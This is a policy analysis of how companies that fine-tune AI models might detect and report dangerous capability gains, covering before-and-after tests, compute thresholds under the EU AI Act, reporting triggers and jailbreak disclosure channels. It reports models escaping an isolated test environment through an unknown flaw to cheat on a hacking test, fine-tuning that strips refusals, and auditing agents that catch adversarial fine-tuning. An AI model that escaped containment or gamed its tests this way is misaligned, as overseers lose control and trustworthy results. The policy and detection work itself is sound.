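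CAPA could pick up changes in a specific domain, as Pacchiardi and colleagues point out, since the tester chooses the questions. But it shows only that two models answer differently, and a model that had lost chemistry knowledge could score as low as one that had gained it. The standard version also needs multiple-choice questions. CAPA's developers suggest an extension for other kinds of test but have not tried it.

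A duty to report dangerous gains therefore requires tests of the dangerous skills themselves. The hacking test would detect the gain in the start-up's model. A model fine-tuned on virology papers would need a biology test. Chemistry would need a separate test, since a gain in one field may leave the others unchanged.

### Predicting the change without a test

Testing every modified model would be a lot of work, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies, or facts about a modification that might predict its effect. They list the money spent, the computing power used (which lawmakers also use as a legal trigger), the amount and variety of training data, and the strength of the change, such as how many parameters the modifier altered. Not every proxy works for every method. For example, quantisation, which stores a model's parameters with fewer digits, uses no training data and almost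 no computing power, so only the strength of the change applies.

Even for fine-tuning alone, the amount of computing power used is only a rough guide to how much a model's capabilities change. Some methods train only a small set of added parameters and use much less computing power than full fine-tuning, so the same amount can have different effects depending on the method. The effect also depends on whether fine-tuning adds a skill or removes one, because adding a skill is much harder.

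For these reasons, Pacchiardi and colleagues want experiments before anyone relies on a proxy. A researcher would choose one method of modification and the proxies that describe it, apply the method at different strengths to several models, and measure how far each model's capability profile moves. If any of the proxies predict this movement well, the regulator can set a threshold on them. For example, they suggest storing three older models at 8, 6 and 4 bits per parameter and checking whether the number of bits predicts the change. They recommend starting with the few methods that most modifiers use. They have proposed these experiments but not run them.

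Before the protocol could help with dangerous gains, the researcher would have to measure the change with hacking, biology and chemistry tests instead of the four general domains. A proxy that predicts changes in those domains would miss the attack tool, just as the profile does. The new tests might show, for example, how many worked examples of security tasks a model usually needs before its exploit-writing improves.

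It would be simpler still if the original developer could calculate in advance the most that a given amount of fine-tuning could change its model. It could then include those changes in its own safety assessment, and modifiers who stayed within the limit would not need to test anything. The AI Act already treats some foreseen changes to high-risk AI systems this way. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for calculating such a limit and doubt that one will appear soon. With the methods behind today's models, nobody can predict in general what a model will learn from new data, so somebody has to test the finished version.

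### Who could run the tests

The start-up is the obvious candidate to detect a gain, since it has both the original and the modified model and knows its training data. Williams and colleagues list a rule requiring modifiers to test for new dangerous capabilities as one option, but warn that a modifier may know too little about the underlying model to recognise a risk. A modifier that uses a hosted model normally can't get a refusal-free copy of the original, so it can't establish a proper baseline. Any modifier may also prefer not to test if a bad result would oblige it to report.

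A host is better placed in some ways because it holds the training data and both the original and modified models, and can watch what customers do with the result. In practice, hosts have mostly checked for harmful output. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company scores each fine-tuned model in 13 categories of such output, including threats, sexual content and advice on committing crimes, and blocks a model that fails too often in any of them. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes checks on both the training data and the finished model for four kinds of harm: violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. The service records only whether the customer may deploy the model. None of these categories measures whether a model has become more skilled at a dangerous task. The start-up's examples of flaws and repairs contain no hate or violence, so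 its model could pass both companies' checks.

A more thorough check is to have an AI agent audit the fine-tuned model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested an agent that had access to the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned one, as a host would. The agent could read the examples, question both models and run a test of harmful requests before giving a risk score from 0 to 10. It was tried on eight models fine-tuned to be harmful in ways that ordinary filters miss, and on five harmless fine-tuned models. With false alarms limited to 1%, the agent with all its tools caught 56.2% of the harmful cases, compared with 19.4% for a standard set of harmful requests and 23.1% for reading the training data alone. Accepting 5% false alarms raised the full agent's rate only to 60.1%.

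This is a large improvement on simple filters, but the agent still missed more than two in five harmful models, and even a 1% false alarm rate becomes a burden when most customers are harmless. The agent was also looking for models that would comply with harmful requests, rather than for capability gains. One of the five harmless models was trained on insecure code written for teaching, which doesn't cause emergent misalignment, but Egler and colleagues did not examine whether it had become better at hacking. A host looking for capability gains could have a similar agent run a set of hacking tasks on both the original and modified models.

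OpenAI's *Deprecations* also shows that the company closed its self-service hosted fine-tuning to new organisations on May 7, 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing customers after January 6, 2027. Customers who still want to fine-tune may switch to another host or download an open-weight model. If they download a model and train it themselves, no host will see the training data.

The original developer usually has the most expertise and can easily make a refusal-free version of its own model for comparison. But the developer of an open-weight model seldom has the modified version, and it may not have a useful baseline either. In mid-2025 Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published about their open-weight models and found no sign that any of the three had tested for dangerous capabilities with the safeguards removed. OpenAI did test gpt-oss this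 way a month later.

A government evaluator can keep its tests secret and compare models from competing companies. The think tank IFP describes CAISI as the US government's main hub for tracking advanced AI, responsible for developing tests and monitoring the field continuously. CAISI or AISI could download a published modified model and compare it with the original. But neither would know that the start-up's version existed unless someone told them. They might also need the start-up's help to test it well, because some fine-tuned models behave dangerously only in response to particular prompts. Egler and colleagues' agent could find such prompts partly because it had the training data.

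### What the tests cost and why they need secrecy

A small company can afford to run an existing automated test. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that 21,730 attempts at tasks, across nine models and nine sets of tests, cost $40,000, or slightly under $2 each. In a separate effort, 242 complete test runs cost $46,000, or about $190 each. These were general tests of AI agents, not tests of dangerous skills, and the price of a run varied by a factor of up to 10,000. Still, the start-up could probably run a modest hacking test on both of its models for hundreds or thousands of dollars.

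Such figures leave out much of the work. *Beyond Success Rate*, for example, includes the costs of using the models and some paid tools, but not the servers or the time analysts spend reviewing results. Someone also has to build the test. For one biology test, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write down more than 100 laboratory procedures they had used themselves. Wallace and colleagues then chose 52 of these and had 12 other experts answer questions about them to see how well people did. A software start-up has no staff who could do this.

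Drawing out a model's full capabilities, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss, can be the most expensive part of testing. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, suggests that thorough and timely testing of new AI capabilities may cost millions of dollars a year. It adds that running a model with a given capability soon becomes much cheaper. A duty could reasonably require a dozen-person company to run a standard hacking test on both its models, but not a search as thorough as OpenAI's.

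Keeping test questions secret makes it harder to share the work of testing. But if the questions become public, they can end up in training data, and a model may then score well because it remembers the answers. This is why OpenAI asked its scientists for procedures that nobody could find online. In the hacking tests, it also blocked websites that contained the solutions.

Some test material is itself dangerous. Dombrowski and colleagues say that the ideal test would ask a model realistic questions, such as how to make a biological weapon more effective, and compare its replies with experts' answers. They know of no such test and warn that publishing one could be a serious security risk. They released 1,111 dangerous questions without answers and relied on harmless ones to measure knowledge. A modifier without access to secret tests has to use similar substitutes, which may fail to measure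 the dangerous skill.

The tests also need containment. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 were taking an internal hacking test. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the models used a previously unknown flaw to escape their isolated environment and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The start-up's model is probably much weaker, but a before-and-after test would have it attack software on rented servers, supervised by people who have never contained such a model.

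## Which changes should trigger a report

Before-and-after tests can reveal a dangerous gain, but a law also has to specify who must run them and which results they must report. Requiring a report for every modification would overwhelm the recipient. Williams and colleagues cite a figure of more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face alone in early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others.

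A notification duty needs a trigger, a fact about the modification that brings the duty into force. Williams and colleagues say a good trigger should track risk closely, be easy to measure, be hard to game and not catch too many harmless cases. It is hard to meet all four conditions at once. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A measured gain in exploit-writing is a much better guide, but it requires testing the modified model.

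### The European Commission's one-third rule

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is normally its original developer, but the Act leaves open when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), this happens only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses training compute as a practical sign of such a difference. It will normally treat the modifier as a provider, with documents to file, if the modification took more than a third as much compute as the original training.

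Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation. If the original developer used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning at 1% of the original compute, which is more than most fine-tuning takes, uses 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/33 of the threshold.

The start-up would fall much further short. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, an April 2025 draft from the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, gives a formula for estimating compute:

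compute ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training run. Suppose the start-up's base model uses 100 billion parameters per token. Then 3 × 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 50 trillion tokens of training. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, so the start-up would have to do roughly 170,000 times as much training to reach the line.

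P is the same in both runs, so it cancels out. For ordinary fine-tuning, a modifier therefore crosses the one-third threshold when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The Commission made the threshold relative because the same data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed threshold would have been stricter for people who modify large models than for people who modify small ones.

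Many original developers don't publish their training compute. If the modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, a fixed compute threshold applies instead. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Act's most heavily regulated class, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs to this class. For other models, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP. The Commission normally regards a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP.

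| Original model | Line if the modifier knows the original compute | Line if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk model, 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 | About 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Other general-purpose model, 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 | About 3.3 × 10^22 |

The fallback is three times stricter in one example and thirty times stricter in the other, so a modifier has good reason to find out the original figure. Even the fallback thresholds are far above what the start-up used.

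### Routes into the systemic-risk class

A modifier that exceeds the threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model and must notify the Commission. Under the AI Office's draft, a modified version of a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP would also have counted as a systemic-risk model if the modification brought the combined compute above 10^25 FLOP and the modifier knew, or should have known, the original model's compute.

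The final section on modifiers leaves this route out. Suppose an original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a modifier adds 2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. Under the draft, the modifier would have had the full systemic-risk duties. Under the final text, it would not normally become a provider, because it has added only 22% of the original compute. An annex does count the compute behind existing weights towards a model's total, so a modifier that had already crossed the one-third threshold could still enter the systemic-risk class. But the annex doesn't clearly cover a modifier below that threshold.

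This looks like a loss. The AI Office wanted the second route because the original model was too small to require a systemic-risk assessment, so nobody would have assessed the modified version. Hacker and Holweg had welcomed the draft rule because it would have stopped companies from escaping the systemic-risk duties by splitting development among several firms.

The European Commission promised to review the guidelines as technology and the market change. In May 2026, its guidelines page still listed only the July 2025 text. In its answers to common questions, the Commission says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

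### What a compute line misses

The one-third rule is fairly easy to apply, because the Commission accepts any reasonable estimate of compute that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. The rule also places almost no burden on harmless modifiers, because hardly anyone exceeds the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently do so and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

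But the amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of the danger it adds. Wei and colleagues' improvements to a hacking agent took at most eight hours on one H100 chip. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in the number format commonly used for training, so eight hours is at most 3 × 10^19 FLOP. The lowest compute threshold that a modifier of a general-purpose model would normally face is over a thousand times higher. In its draft, the AI Office assumed that no modification yet changed systemic risk significantly. Results like these make that assumption hard to accept, at least for hacking.

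Modifiers can also game a compute threshold. Williams and colleagues point out that a modifier could stop just below it or arrange its training to use less compute. Several companies could each add 20% more compute to the same model in turn without any of them crossing the threshold alone. Scaffolding doesn't count toward the threshold, and neither does the compute used to train a parent model for distillation. A customer that fine-tunes a hosted model may not count as the modifier, because the Commission thinks control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the change.

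California's legislature had passed a bill with a similar threshold a year earlier. SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned such a model would have become responsible for the result as its developer only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer's duties would have extended to the modified version. For the smallest covered models, the fine-tuning threshold was 30% of the original compute, close to the Commission's third. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing partly that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. Later evidence on fine-tuning supports that argument.

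A compute threshold might still be useful as a backstop, because someone who uses a third of the original training compute to modify a model has probably changed it in ways that the original developer's tests didn't cover. But it can't be the main trigger for a duty to report dangerous gains, since the start-up and nearly everyone like it would be exempt.

### Safeguards, capability and knowledge

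The table compares the main candidates, drawing on Williams and colleagues' list of strengths and weaknesses.

| Trigger | Does it track danger? | Is it easy to measure? | Is it hard to game? | Does it spare harmless modifiers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above a line | Poorly | Yes | No, a modifier can stop just short | Yes, if the line is high |
| Size of the modifier's company | Hardly at all | Yes | No, a small subsidiary can do the work | Spares small firms, harmless or not |
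| Training data on a dangerous subject | Fairly well within that subject | Not always, since ordinary and dangerous biology overlap | Partly | Depends on how broad the list of subjects is |
| Altered safeguards | Well for misuse, but not for new abilities | Usually | Partly | No, if accidental changes count |
| Measured gain on a dangerous task | Very well | No, it takes a test after the change | Partly, since a modifier can test carelessly | Yes, if the required gain is large |
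| Warning from the original developer | As well as the developer understands its model | Yes | Yes for the modifier, less so for the developer | Only if the warning is specific |
| The modifier's own knowledge | Well | No, knowledge is hard to prove | No, a modifier can avoid finding out | Yes |

Each trigger fails in some cases, so Williams and colleagues combine several into a three-question test. They designed it to identify which modifiers a regulator should oversee if voluntary guidance and rules for original developers prove insufficient, but it could also determine who must report.

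1. Do the rules already cover the original model? If not, the modifier has no duty.
2. Has the modifier significantly altered the model's safeguards, intentionally or knowingly? If so, the duty applies. The modifier might be exempt if the original developer has shown that the model can't pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards.
3. Does the modifier have any other reason to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk? If so, the duty applies.

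Williams and colleagues suggest three signs that a regulator could use for the last question. The original developer may have explicitly warned that this kind of change could be too risky. The modified model may be much better than the original at tasks used in high-risk fields. The modification may also have used a lot of compute, perhaps 10% of the level at which the original developers' own duties begin. If those duties began at 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for modifications would be 10^24. The fine-tuning run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP would still be below it, but by a factor of about three instead of 33. Some modifiers can't estimate their compute well, so they mention the amount of fine-tuning data as an alternative.

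Suppose the rules cover the start-up's base model. The start-up did not set out to change the safeguards, so it has no duty to report under the second question, even if the fine-tuning weakened them by accident. This is sensible, because otherwise the duty would apply to a great many harmless projects. Under the third question, the duty begins as soon as the start-up's engineer sees the exploits work. Before then it probably had no duty, unless somebody had warned it.

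With a specific warning from the original developer, the start-up would have had reason to believe its project was risky before it began, and would have known to test for exploits. The regulator would also have found it much easier to show that the start-up had received a warning than to prove what its staff had guessed.

The weakness is that the original developer decides what to warn about. It could protect itself by announcing that any fine-tuning might create unacceptable risks. If such a blanket warning counted, everyone who modified the model would have to report. A legislature would therefore have to require warnings to name the kind of change and the danger. But an original developer that has never fine-tuned its model for hacking has nothing specific to warn about.

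The first question keeps the law from spreading to models that nobody regulates, but it also has a drawback. Williams and colleagues accept that a less advanced model could, in theory, become too dangerous after enough improvement. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model that beat much larger ones at network defence makes this a practical concern. If the rules covered only the largest original models, someone who built a strong attack tool from a small model would have no duty to report it, even if they knew what they had made.

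### Consequence scanning

Hacker and Holweg considered two simpler approaches before proposing their own. A regulator could treat every fine-tuned model as substantially changed until thorough tests show otherwise. This accounts for how unpredictable fine-tuning is, but many small companies could not afford the tests. The regulator could instead assume that changes using little compute are harmless, as the AI Office preferred. Hacker and Holweg call this assumption technically incorrect, because even minimal fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment.

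They propose a compute and consequence scanning test instead. It keeps the one-third compute threshold but also requires every modifier to assess, in a structured way, what harm its change could cause. This scan comes from failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to rank possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection. A modifier becomes a provider if it crosses the compute threshold or the scan reveals a major risk, unless it has extensive evidence to the contrary.

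| Change | Would the modifier normally become a provider? |
|---|---|
| The model looks up documents in an ordinary company archive | No |
| The model looks up documents from an atomic oversight agency | Yes, because of the sensitive content |
| The model looks up outdated maintenance manuals, and a worker is hurt | No, because the fault lies in the choice of documents and liability law deals with it |
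| Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data | No |
| Fine-tuning on news reports, after which the model falsely accuses someone of a crime | Yes |
| Training a chatbot on human ratings that overlook psychological warning signs, after which it gives suicidal advice | Yes |
| A standing instruction to produce hate speech | Possibly, though such instructions are usually a minor change |
| Altering parameters to remove refusals | Yes, however little compute it takes |

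The scan can distinguish cases that a compute threshold would treat alike. The two archive cases use the same technique and no training compute, and differ only in what the documents contain.

The scan would probably have caught the start-up's project before training began. A security engineer who had to list the ways the project could go wrong would soon think of exploits, because finding a flaw and using it require overlapping knowledge. The list might take an afternoon to write, and the start-up would then know which dangerous skill to test for.

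But the scan relies on the judgement of a company that would rather answer no. Even honest engineers might disagree about what counts as a major risk, and Hacker and Holweg offer reasoned examples, not trials in which several companies scanned the same project. One of their criteria could even exempt the start-up. It treats a change as insubstantial if the model improves in several areas of risk and worsens in only one, as long as the improvements matter most for its intended purpose. The start-up could argue that its model misses fewer flaws, raises fewer false alarms and has got worse only in its potential for attacks. Elsewhere, Hacker and Holweg treat a substantial increase in any one relevant risk as enough, and only this stricter reading makes sense for a duty to report dangerous capabilities.

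The scan also covers many serious harms that don't show a model has learned to do something dangerous, such as false accusations and biased insurance decisions. A reporting duty could use the same method with a short list of harms, such as attacks on computer systems and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

### Tiers of change in medicine and aviation

Regulators of medicines and aircraft have long sorted changes by their likely effect on safety. In the EU and UK, according to Williams and colleagues, a drug manufacturer can make a minor change to a licensed drug, such as a slight adjustment to the production process, and notify the regulator, but it needs approval before making a major change that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness. A company selling a generic copy must show that the copy is equivalent to the original. In the United States, for example, the copy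 must have the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength.

A change to an aircraft is minor if it doesn't appreciably affect weight, balance, structural strength, reliability or operation. A company that wants to fit new wing tips to save fuel needs a supplemental type certificate. To get one, it must show that the new part is sound and test how the change affects the whole aircraft. After a very extensive change, such as a fundamental redesign of the flight-control software, the authorities may require a new certificate, as they would for a new aircraft.

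Applied to AI, this approach would give modifiers three levels of duty. They would keep a record of routine changes, notify someone of changes that might affect a dangerous ability, and wait for a response before releasing a model with a serious gain in such an ability. The amount of work involved would not matter. Aviation rules also take no account of how long a job took, and an afternoon's work can ruin an aircraft's balance.

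The aircraft system relies on two conditions that are mostly missing for AI. Aviation authorities start from an approved design with known properties, so they can check how a change affects each one, but most open-weight models have no approved baseline. Aircraft engineers can also usually predict how a new part will affect weight and balance, while the start-up would have to test its model before it could sort the change into the right tier.

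The AI Act comes closest to this model in its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. A change to one of these systems can be substantial if the initial safety assessment did not foresee it, so a company can describe in advance the changes it expects to make. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank on European regulation, gives the example of a hospital that uses four linked AI systems. The first estimates the risk of surgery, and its maker updates it under a plan declared in advance. The update improves the estimates and probably isn't substantial by itself. But two of the other systems use those estimates, one to advise on anaesthetic and one to decide when to alert staff, and both may now receive inputs outside the range their makers tested.

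The same problem arises for a notification duty when a modified model becomes part of a larger system. A small improvement in the model's ability to write exploits may matter little until someone connects it to software that can scan networks and run them. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification of high-risk systems. CERRE notes that systems built on general-purpose models usually lack an initial assessment to compare a change against, so those guidelines may not transfer easily to the start-up's case.

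### Earlier warning levels

If a modifier has to report only once its model can cause serious harm, whoever receives the report has little time to act. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) proposes reporting the simpler skills that a model develops before it reaches that point. The paper addresses the companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises from a 2024 summit in Seoul, but its proposal could also apply to modifiers.

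The proposal defines a precursory capability as a skill that a more dangerous action requires. Someone who wants to empty a bank vault, for example, must first be able to get into it. Evaluators arrange these skills in a causal order leading to the final capability and divide the sequence into zones. A company would then know what to report, when and to whom as its model moved from one zone to the next.

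An invented sequence for the start-up might look like this:

1. find a flaw in a program
2. make the program crash by using the flaw
3. control what the program does after the crash
4. write an exploit that works on a test machine
5. break into a defended network without help

The start-up's product needs only the first skill, which many ordinary security tools have, so a duty that began there would cover much of the security industry. If the duty began at the third step, the start-up would have to report before its model could write a complete exploit, which would give the original developer or a regulator some time to prepare. The zones would also be clearer to the start-up than an instruction to "report dangerous gains", because it can test for each step.

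This works best if a model learns the skills in order and someone tests it at each stage. An original developer can test a model repeatedly during months of training, but the start-up's fine-tuning may take a weekend, and the model could pass from the first step to the fourth before anyone tests it. A model that lacks the skill for the third step may also still help an attacker, because a person, an ordinary program or a second model could supply that step. Setting the reporting level earlier in the sequence also means that more models will reach it without being dangerous.

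### How false alarms could overwhelm the recipient

Suppose there are a million modified models, of which 100 are dangerous. Every modifier runs a test that catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The test would flag 90 dangerous models and about 10,000 harmless ones. If every flag triggered a report, fewer than one report in a hundred would concern a dangerous model, even though the test is quite accurate.

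A reviewer who spent one working day on each report would need about 46 years to read them all. Reports of real dangers could go unread for months among thousands of false alarms. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how many dangerous modified models exist. But even if there were 1,000, ten times the number assumed here, false reports would still outnumber true ones by about 11 to one.

A narrower first filter changes the result. Suppose modifiers have to run the test only if they trained on material about a listed danger, deliberately altered safeguards or received a specific warning from the original developer. Suppose also this filter sends 90% of the dangerous models to the test but only 2% of the harmless ones.

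| | Everyone tests | Filter first, then test |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 1,000,000 | About 20,100 |
| Dangerous models reported | 90 | 81 |
| Harmless models reported | About 10,000 | About 200 |
| Dangerous models missed | 10 | 19 |
| Share of reports that are true | 0.9% | 29% |

With the filter, the reviewer could finish in a little over a year, and nearly a third of the reports would be worth reviewing. The modifiers would save even more. If a test cost $190, about the average for a complete run of one of Hugging Face's general test suites, testing every model would cost $190 million, while testing only those that passed the filter would cost about $4 million. However, nine additional dangerous models would go unreported.

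Repeating the test on every flagged model would also reduce false alarms. If the two results were independent, 81 true reports and about 100 false ones would remain. But all one million modifiers would still have to run the first test, and the results would probably not be independent, because whatever made a harmless model look dangerous the first time might well do so again.

A filter helps only if it selects dangerous models for testing. The one-third compute threshold would remove almost all the false alarms, but also almost all the true reports. A filter based on subject matter would select the start-up's model, because its training data consists of security flaws. It would work less well for the kind of model that Kaunismaa and colleagues studied, which became better at chemical-weapons tasks after fine-tuning on harmless material. A company that trained such a model as a chemistry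 tutor would have no reason to test it. For cases like this, the law would also need a trigger based on knowledge, so that anyone who discovered the danger would have to report it, whether or not the filter had required a test.

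## Reports from modifiers to the original developer

Once the start-up knows that its model writes working exploits, it needs to tell someone who can use the information, and the original developer is an obvious recipient. The developer's staff know the base model best, can repeat the experiment, and may be about to release a successor with the same weakness. But the EU AI Act does not oblige modifiers to tell the original developer, and few developers have a suitable channel for such reports.

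### What a report would contain

A good report would give the developer's staff enough information to judge the danger and try the modification themselves. The test results in this example are invented.

| Item | The start-up's entry | Why the developer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and version | The exact release the start-up downloaded | To test the right model |
| Kind of change | Fine-tuning on about 100 million tokens of security flaws and their repairs, no added tools | To repeat the experiment |
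| Tests run | Exploit-writing on 100 flaws, with the same tools and time for both models and the original's refusals removed | To tell a capability gain from safeguard removal |
| Result | 40 working exploits, against 2 for the original | To judge how serious the gain is |
| Who has the modified model | Twelve employees, no customers yet, weights unpublished | To judge how urgent it is |

The start-up can supply most of this easily if it has kept records. Food companies in the EU must know who supplied each product and whom they sold it to, so that inspectors can trace a contaminated ingredient in both directions. Williams and colleagues suggest that regulators could similarly require modifiers to record which model they started from and how they changed it.

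The start-up could send a short notice at once and the test results later, because an engineer who has just watched three exploits work does not yet have a score for the original model. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of software and connected devices, requires manufacturers to report in stages when attackers are already using a flaw. They must send authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

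The start-up should leave the exploits and the training examples out of its report. Both would be useful to a thief, and the developer doesn't need them to decide whether to investigate.

### What the developer could do next

The developer of a hosted model may already have the training data and the modified version on its servers, so its staff mainly need the report to know where to look. They can run the exploit test themselves, suspend the version and search for other customers who trained on similar data. They can also change the rules for all customers. Williams and colleagues list several possible measures, including monitoring for training data on dangerous subjects, capping the compute that customers may use for fine-tuning, and vetting customers before they make large changes. One report could therefore lead to checks on many other projects, though some customers would find ways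 around them.

The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this to copies that people have already downloaded, but it can revise its risk assessment. It may have to if it has signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that covers systemic-risk models. Signatories must update their safety report to the AI Office if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for releasing the model no longer holds. One example is a material change in capabilities through further training. The Code is unclear on whether a stranger's fine-tuning counts, but a report like the start-up's would at least make it hard to claim that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

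Signatories also commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model where necessary. For open weights, these steps can only stop new downloads from the developer's own page.

A report is more useful for the next release. Before publishing the successor, the developer could fine-tune it on similar data and see whether the same skill appears. If it does, the developer could change the training data, offer the model only through its own servers at first, or hold back the weights. The developer could also warn other modifiers, but none of these steps makes the start-up's copy safer.

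### Contract terms in place of a legal duty

A modifier that stays below the European Commission's one-third compute threshold normally has no duties as a provider. According to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), neither the EU AI Act nor the Commission's guidelines settle who is responsible for a lightly modified model. Orrick infers that the original developer remains responsible, except perhaps where the modifier sells the model under its own name. The official documentation templates call for information about fine-tuned versions, but the Act doesn't require modifiers to give the developer that information, so the developer may have to describe a model it has never seen.

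Orrick recommends that developers fill the gap with seven contract terms. Some would help a developer learn about dangerous capabilities, and others could discourage modifiers from reporting them.

| Term | Likely effect in the start-up's case |
|---|---|
| Timely reports of modifications | The developer learns that fine-tuning took place, but not about the exploits unless the term mentions capabilities |
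| A right to audit the modifier | The developer could inspect the project, and perhaps test the model |
| Documents that the developer needs under the AI Act | The start-up describes its training data and method |
| Payment for updating the developer's regulatory documents | Reporting becomes more expensive |
| Compensation for fines that the modifier's breach causes | The start-up has a reason to comply, but also a reason to hide a breach |
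| Limits on permitted modifications | A ban on training with exploits might still allow training with flaws and repairs |
| A modifier that releases the model under its own name becomes the provider | Legal duties move to the start-up, and the developer has less reason to ask for reports |

Orrick designed these terms to keep the developer within the law. A developer that also wants to hear about dangerous gains would have to ask for reports of them specifically, for example by listing tasks that a modifier must report if its version can do them and the original could not. The terms suit hosted models best, because the developer or host has an account and an address for each customer.

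Open-weight developers face a further limit. The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from certain obligations, as the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* notes. According to Orrick, a model qualifies only if its licence lets people freely access, use, modify and redistribute it. The Commission accepts specific safety terms that reasonably restrict use where it would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, but nobody has defined which terms meet that condition.

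A narrow duty to report would probably have a better chance of fitting within the exemption than most items on Orrick's list, because the start-up could still use, change and share the model after telling the developer about the exploits. Audits, payments and limits on fine-tuning are much harder to reconcile with a right to modify freely. The exemption also matters less for the most capable models. Article 53 of the Act excludes systemic-risk models from it, so their developers have no exemption to lose by adding a reporting term.

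The security review in Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 shows that an open-weight licence can include a safety condition. A licence could also require modifiers to report dangerous new capabilities to the developer, but Z.ai would seldom discover that a modifier had failed to report.

### Voluntary guidance and the Code of Practice

The voluntary guidance that Williams and colleagues want governments to publish would include five recommendations for modifiers:

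- Choose models whose developers have a responsible-use policy, and follow it.
- Choose models whose developers accept incident reports, and report any incident promptly.
- Choose models that come with technical documentation, and update it after a change.
- Avoid changes that are likely to increase risk, where possible.
- If a change may have increased risk, assess it, perhaps together with the original developer, and deploy the model only if the risk can be brought down to an acceptable level.

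The last recommendation fits the start-up best. It would bring the developer in before the start-up sold anything, though only if the start-up chose to involve the developer. The guidance would also put some pressure on developers to set up a channel for reports, since modifiers who followed it would avoid models without one. That pressure may be weak when a model without a channel is cheaper or better.

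Non-binding guidance can still have legal effects. Williams and colleagues note that a court might use it to decide whether a company had taken reasonable care. If someone stole the start-up's model and used it in an attack, the victim's lawyers could ask why the start-up had ignored published advice.

The Code of Practice, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, commits signatories to telling modifiers, users and others about direct channels, "if available", for reporting serious incidents to the developer or the authorities. This commitment doesn't require a developer to create such a channel, and it doesn't cover reports of new capabilities. Elsewhere, the Code lists anonymous reporting channels, incident forms and rewards for finding flaws as examples of how a developer might monitor a released model. A developer could use any of these to collect capability reports, but none is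 compulsory.

### Where a report could go today

The existing channels mostly deal with jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards without changing its parameters. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how leading developers treat people who report jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both work in AI safety research and have reported jailbreaks themselves.

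In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were by one account the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies ran reward programmes for reports of jailbreaks that help with biological, chemical or similar weapons. Researchers had to be admitted to a programme, sign a nondisclosure agreement and accept the company's grading against unpublished criteria. They could not reveal their findings without the company's consent, and it was unclear whether they could warn another developer whose model had the same weakness.

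Anthropic's programme for reporting hacking jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 had looser terms. Anyone could submit a report without signing a nondisclosure agreement. They could also tell other affected developers, and could publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme paid no reward. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened it because of outside pressure, after the US government had the model shut down over an alleged jailbreak.

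Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google pointed people to the feedback buttons in its products, which have no space to describe a method. SpaceXAI gave an email address. When Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, the company sent only an automated reply.

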